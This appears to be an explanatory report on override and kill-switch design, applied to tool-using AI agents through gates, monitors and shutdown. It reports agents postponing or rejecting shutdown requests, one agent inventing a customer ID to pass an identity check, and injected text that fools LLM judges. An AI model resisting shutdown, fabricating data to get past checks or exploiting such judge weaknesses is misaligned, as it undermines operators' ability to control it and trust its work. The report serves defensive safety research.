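A failure in the override should stop the system, as it does with a heartbeat or a closed loop, unless stopping is dangerous. In that case, designers need another fallback first. For example, a drone over a crowd shouldn't cut its motors because its kill switch has a flat battery, unless it has something like the automatic parachute that the AAIB lists among available safety systems.

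The override also needs a log that the main system cannot alter. At Salem, a computer printout revealed on 26 February that the automatic shutdown had already failed on the 22nd. If staff had examined the printout sooner, they could have repaired the breakers before the second failure.

### What an attacker could do with the override

An override can also give attackers a new way to block a stop that people need, or to order one that they don't. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a UK security agency's slogan, "if it's not secure it's not safe". They describe safety as concerning the harm a system does to its surroundings, and security as concerning the harm its surroundings do to the system.

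Whether the added risk is worthwhile depends largely on what commands the override accepts. To use invented figures, suppose a machine has a dangerous failure once in ten years that does 1,000 units of harm. An override that prevents nine out of ten such failures prevents an average of 90 units of harm a year. If attackers forge a stop command once in five years and each forged stop does 10 units of harm, they add only 2 units a year. But suppose the override is a backup controller that accepts steering commands by radio. If an attacker takes it over once in 50 years and does 10,000 units of harm, that adds 200 units a year, more than twice what the override prevents. A channel that accepts only a stop command is much safer to add than one that lets a remote user steer.

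A stop-only channel can still be dangerous if people depend on the machine. In the earlier example of a service that directs ambulances, a sudden stop did 400 units of harm. One forged stop every five years would do an average of 80 units of harm a year and cancel most of the benefit.

Designers can make forgery harder by requiring approval from more than one person. Suppose each of four officials has a 95% chance of being reachable in an emergency and a 1% chance each year of having a credential stolen. If any one of them can order a stop, someone is almost always available, but an attacker has a 3.9% chance each year of getting a working credential. If a stop needs any two of the four, enough officials are available 99.95% of the time, and the attacker's chance of getting the credentials falls to 0.06%. The extra approval takes time, so it is best kept for stops that would do serious harm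 if forged. For a factory robot, anyone nearby should be able to press the stop button.

These percentages assume that the officials' credentials are independent. If all four are stored in the same password manager, one theft lets an attacker order a stop, and one outage could prevent all four officials from ordering one.

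## Whether the method carries over to software agents

A monitor can calculate whether a car will stop before a wall because the car obeys equations of motion. A software agent, meaning a language model that works by calling tools, has no such equations, and there is no agreed safe set for the email accounts, databases and bank accounts it can change. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, recommend Simplex as a pattern for supervising agents but say how to adapt it remains an open question. According to *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), one difficulty is that nobody can list in advance all the ways an agent might fail.

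Whether an action is harmful can also depend on its context, such as who asked for it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) paired each of 123 tool calls with two contexts. In one, the trusted user had asked for the action, and in the other, the same request came from untrusted tool output, such as a web page the agent had read. The call was identical in both, so a monitor that saw only the call could do no better than chance. When given the context, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 of the 123 pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in 15 and gave both versions the same score in the other 108.

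Software agents are easier to override than aircraft in one respect, because a tool call can usually wait while the monitor calculates, but an aircraft keeps moving. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a blocked software action leaves nothing physical behind, whereas a robot may already have dropped something or hit somebody.

### Simplex for an agent that uses tools

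A language model produces only text. To send an email or pay a bill, it writes a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, and ordinary software carries out the request. Designers can put a *gate* between the model and this software to check each request before it is carried out. The table compares this gate with the monitor in the example of the vehicle and the wall.

| Part of Simplex | Vehicle and wall | Agent that pays invoices |
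|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | Learned driving system | Language model |
| Proposed command | Acceleration for the next period | A tool call, such as "pay invoice 12" |
| State | Position and speed | Record of the actions that have taken effect |
| Safe set | States from which braking still works | Records that break no rule so far |
| Monitor | Evaluates *h* | Checks the proposed call against the record and the rules |
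| Backup | Full braking | Refuses the call, substitutes a harmless one or passes it to a person |

A car that hasn't hit the wall may already be unable to stop in time, so its safe set is smaller than its constraint set. For the gate, the two sets are the same if the rules only forbid actions. The gate can always block the next call, and a blocked call adds nothing to the record, so a record that breaks no rule now can stay that way indefinitely. The gate therefore needs no equivalent of a braking distance. This reasoning fails when inaction does harm, as it would for an agent that directs ambulances.

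The gate still depends on trusted parts. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, assumes that the host application and the enforcement code are trustworthy. It treats tool outputs and the model's plans as untrusted, and does not rely on instructions in ordinary language as a security boundary. Mythos 5, for example, sometimes ignored the "DO NOT ATTACK" heading. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing language models' advice to industrial plants, adopts Simplex's practice of distrusting the model at the point of execution, but acknowledges that Simplex's formal guarantees don't carry over with the design.

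A gate that checks each call separately will miss harm that builds up over many calls. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks the permissions an agent has used, its spending and its repeated unsafe attempts. The monitor also applies nine fixed rules, on matters such as irreversible actions and budget limits, and searches each call for passwords and sensitive file paths. A learned risk score helps it decide which plans to escalate, so part of the monitor still depends on machine learning.

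The record also has to cover every agent that shares a resource. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes two agents with a joint budget of $100,000. If each checks the budget before the other's payment appears in the record, each can spend $60,000 without breaking a rule. A shared gate prevents this if it handles one payment at a time and updates the record before checking the next.

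### What a gate can guarantee

Ray proves which rules a gate can enforce. A gate is *sound* if the actions that take effect never break the rule, whatever the model proposes. It is *transparent* if it never changes a sequence of actions that already obeys the rule. A gate that refuses every action is only sound, and one that allows every action is only transparent.

In this theory, a *safety property* is a rule for which every violation occurs within finitely many actions and later actions cannot repair it. By Ray's theorem, a gate can be both sound and transparent for a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise which records still obey it. The gate needs enough memory and access to the relevant facts to recognise those records.

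"No payment before approval" is such a rule. Suppose a manager must approve the payee and amount of each invoice, and each approval allows one payment. The gate keeps a list of unused approvals, which starts empty. When the manager approves an invoice, the gate adds the invoice's number, payee and amount to the list. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate checks the list for an exact match. If it finds one, it allows the payment and deletes the entry.

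| Event | Unused approvals before the event | Gate's response |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes paying Acme $400 for invoice 12 | None | Refuses |
| Manager approves $400 to Acme for invoice 12 | None | Adds the approval |
| Agent proposes paying Acme $4,000 for invoice 12 | Invoice 12, Acme, $400 | Refuses |
| Agent proposes paying Acme $400 for invoice 12 | Invoice 12, Acme, $400 | Allows, then deletes the approval |
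| Agent proposes the same payment again | None | Refuses |

A payment takes effect only if its approval is on the list, and only the manager can add an approval, so the manager must have approved every payment before it takes effect. This holds even if a forged email has convinced the model that the manager agreed. But the approval must come through a system that the agent can't write to. If the agent can log in as the manager, the gate will let through an unauthorised payment even though it applies its rule correctly.

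By contrast, no gate can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The gate has to allow or block each payment before a confirmation could arrive. If it blocks the payment, it may stop a sequence that would have obeyed the rule. If it allows the payment and no confirmation ever arrives, the rule is broken and the money has gone. The violation also never becomes definite, because the confirmation could always come later.

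Designers can sometimes replace such a rule with an enforceable one. The gate could hold each payment until the confirmation arrives, which turns the rule into "no payment before confirmation". That works for a confirmation from the manager but not for a receipt from the payee, who has to be paid first. The gate could also refuse all other work while a confirmation is outstanding, but it can't make the payee send one. Simplex has a similar limit, since a backup that brakes can keep a car from hitting a wall without getting it to its destination.

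Simple rules are also easier to check before use. Ray shows that if rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can always determine whether a set of rules would ever block anything. A program can determine this for a more limited class of rules, whose counters only rise, including spending caps, rate limits and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission.

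### Rules that depend on meaning

Many important rules can't be enforced by checking a list alone. To enforce "never email personal data to anyone outside the approved list", a gate can look up the recipient, but something also has to judge whether the text contains personal data. This judge is usually another language model, which makes mistakes. Ray shows that if the information about an action is fixed, then for any given rate of missed violations, the rate of false refusals can't go below a certain minimum. Combining or wrapping judges that use the same information can't lower that minimum.

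In Ray's tests, limiting missed violations made judges refuse many legitimate instructions. He had 23 judges score 132 instructions, of which 97 were legitimate and 35 were goals that an attacker might plant in an agent's data. When he set the judges' thresholds to miss at most 5% of violations, every judge refused everything, because there were too few violations to set a finer threshold. With a target of 10%, the model Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the violations but refused 78% of the legitimate instructions. Ray then added a short phrase suggesting that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the share of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. Misleading text can therefore fool the judge as well as the agent.

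Ray also ran an agent through 949 tasks that contained planted attacks. The attack succeeded in 45 tasks without a gate and in four with a gate that used a small model as the judge. But this gate refused 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. The refusals changed what the agent did next, so recordings of an agent without a gate don't reliably show how it will behave with one.

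Converting a written policy into exact rules can also introduce errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and identified this step as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. For now, people have to write or check the rules.

### A test of gates without a judge

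In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested gates that use only fixed rules and the current contents of a database. Their agent handled customer requests for a simulated airline. The airline's policy forbade some cancellations and changes, but the software tools carried out any correctly formatted request. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong even though no tool had reported an error.

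The researchers wrote four gates that could read the database but not change it. When a gate refused a call, it sent the agent a reason. The researchers ran 50 tasks five times each with gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The success rate rose from 29.6% without gates to 42.0% with them, and the share of tasks in which all five runs succeeded rose from 8% to 26%. With 15 new runs of each task, the success rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

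Nearly all of this gain came from one gate. Reddy and colleagues checked each refusal against the correct solution to the task:

| Gate | Refusals | Share of refusals that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible reservations | 161 | 100% |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 78% |
| Apply the baggage allowance | 42 | 5% |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate was as predictable as the cancellation gate, but it was nearly always wrong. A fixed rule guarantees only that the gate will apply it as written. Like a car's emergency braking, such a gate also covers only the hazards in its specification.

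In one task, a customer lied to get a forbidden cancellation. The agent believed the customer, but the cancellation gate still worked because it checked the reservation. Across two models and several settings, the agent with gates handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, while each version without gates did so at most once in 16.

The more capable gpt-5.2 still attempted forbidden changes, and the same gates raised its success from 61.2% to 71.6%. The researchers ran that experiment only once and call the result suggestive. They also developed and tested the gates on the same tasks. Gates brought no improvement in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced the policy. If a gate's own code failed, it let the call through. This avoids false refusals in an experiment, but a gate used as an override should refuse the call.

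### Blocking unsafe steps does not finish the task safely

After a gate refuses an action, the agent still has to finish its task. In one of the airline tasks, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five times. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem on a larger scale, in 2,970 runs with two small models. The system intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without a violation. After a refusal, it succeeded at most 21% of the time, and almost never in the harder shop tasks. Many of the tasks it completed were unsafe because it had invented a customer's identification number to get past an identity check.

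This result is weaker evidence about gates than it first appears. The checker was the same language model as the agent, with a different prompt. After three attempts in one turn, the system let the last proposal through even if the checker had rejected it. A strict gate would have blocked those rejected proposals, though the agent might still have failed to find a permitted way to finish. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding at their lowest level because it rests on one study.

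An operator also cannot tell whether a run was safe by checking that the agent finished its task. In tests of agents that work with files and other office tools, *AgentS4D* (2026) classified 4,461 runs as unsafe, and 97% of them met the criteria for completing the task.

Refusing an action partway through a task can itself do harm. Suppose an agent has cancelled a customer's old flight, and the gate then refuses the new booking. Both decisions may follow the rules, but the customer is left without a flight. According to Dantas and colleagues, the guarantees of current runtime monitors cover only single steps or short sequences, so they don't rule this out. The agent needs a fallback that deals with the unfinished work, such as restoring the old booking or passing the case to a person.

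Qin and colleagues tested a fallback of this kind on simulated robot agents. A layer outside the agent checked actions beforehand, watched them as they ran, and could reverse them or call in a person. When conditions changed during a task, the layer reduced how often the agent carried on unsafely from 100% of cases to 22%. Filters that only checked actions beforehand detected none of these problems. Yu and colleagues propose a simpler remedy for agents that get stuck, which is to watch for repeated tool calls and force the agent to stop. They tested their design only on recordings of older models doing four tasks.

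### Asking an agent to stop

An operator may want to stop the whole agent instead of refusing single calls. The in-band way to do this is to send the agent a message. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents respond by cutting off recorded tasks and inserting a shutdown request. It tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and coding agents). It used six requests, ranging from a plain order to stop to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget, at ten points in each task, for 63,000 tests in total.

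The agent could stop, postpone the shutdown, reject it, or first have a separate program check the request's digital signature. The researchers counted postponing, rejecting and carrying on with the task as non-compliance. They counted replies that neither stopped nor continued the work as no decision.

| Tasks | Stopped | Did not comply | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 96.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
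| Terminal-Bench 2 | 90.3% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| SWE-chat | 96.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

In separate runs on the first two collections, the shutdown request arrived as ordinary text and the agent could not check who had sent it. Biyani and colleagues report that non-compliance then rose sharply, for example from 0% to 23% for Claude Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench. That comparison exaggerates the change, because only the runs without verification counted a reply with no decision as non-compliance. The share of agents that stopped is a fairer measure. The last column of the table covers another test, in which stopping was the wrong response because the researchers had hidden the shutdown request in a file or query result that the agent read during its work.

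| Model | Stopped on SWE-bench, with verification / without | Stopped on Terminal-Bench, with verification / without | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% / 93.3% | 98.8% / 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% / 100% | 99.4% / 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% / 99.7% | 99.7% / 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 96.3% / 89.0% | 94.1% / 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.6% / 84.0% | 71.5% / 93.3% | 5 of 32 |
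| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% / 96.3% | 93.9% / 77.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 97.4% / 91.3% | 73.9% / 52.5% | 0 of 32 |

Most models stopped more often when they could verify the sender. DeepSeek stopped less often on Terminal-Bench, perhaps because the verification procedure required an exact reply format, and a fifth of its replies there registered no decision. The three models that stopped most reliably on Terminal-Bench when they could verify the sender were also the easiest to stop with a hidden request that they could not verify.

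Refusing a request from an unknown sender can be sensible. Suppose that ignoring a genuine order to stop does 200 units of harm and obeying a forged one does 10. If the agent assigns a 1% chance to the order being genuine, carrying on has an expected loss of 2 and stopping has one of 9.9. At 10%, carrying on has an expected loss of 20 and stopping has one of 9. The right response to the same order therefore depends on the agent's beliefs about its source. An operator may need to stop the agent because its beliefs are wrong, but those same beliefs determine whether it obeys. In 39% of the non-compliant replies on Terminal-Bench, agents described the request as suspicious, even though they could have checked it.

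A signature makes the source easier to establish, but the model still has to request the check and act on the result. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant replies came after the agent had received confirmation that the request was genuine. Some of these agents may have misunderstood the commands. In 18.5% of the non-compliant replies for which the researchers could classify a reason, the agent accepted the shutdown but used the command for postponing it. Other agents put the task first. After the warning about its budget, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." In an earlier shutdown test, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that three models stopped resisting once the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority over the task.

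ShutdownMod recorded only the models' replies. The test software blocked any further work they attempted, and the models had no opportunity to disable the shutdown mechanism or persuade the operator not to use it. High stop rates therefore show that a model usually agrees to stop when asked, not that its operators can always stop it.

### Ending the process from outside

The out-of-band alternative is for a separate controller to check the operator's signature and end the agent's process at one of the levels where a kill switch can act. This would work equally well on Grok and Qwen, because the model doesn't have to recognise the order, accept it as genuine or choose the right command. It would also end a loop in which the agent keeps repeating a refused call.

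An external stop would also remove the conflict between obeying genuine stop requests and ignoring hidden ones. Operators would no longer need the model to obey stop messages, so developers could train it to ignore any that appear in files and web pages. An attacker could still forge a stop by stealing the operator's key, but the operator can protect a key without knowing what the model believes.

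Like any cut-off, ending the agent's process would not undo its past actions, stop its copies or queued jobs on other machines, or remove any reason it had to avoid shutdown. The operator would still have to know when to act. Ending the process could also leave a task half finished, for example if the agent had cancelled a flight but not yet booked a new one.

The gate's record also has to persist after the agent is stopped. If the record is kept in the agent's process, stopping the agent erases it. An agent that had spent $90,000 of a $100,000 budget could then spend another $100,000 after a restart, and the gate would have no record of any permissions the user had withdrawn.

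Designers can combine the two ways of stopping an agent, as a category 1 emergency stop does for a machine. The controller sends the agent a request to stop and starts a timer, for example for 30 seconds. During that time, the gate allows only calls that finish or reverse a change already in progress. When the timer runs out, the controller ends the process regardless of the agent's reply. This gives a cooperative agent time to leave its work in order, while an agent that doubts the request is limited to those few calls until the timer runs out. If even those calls could do serious harm, the operator can skip the request and end the process at once.
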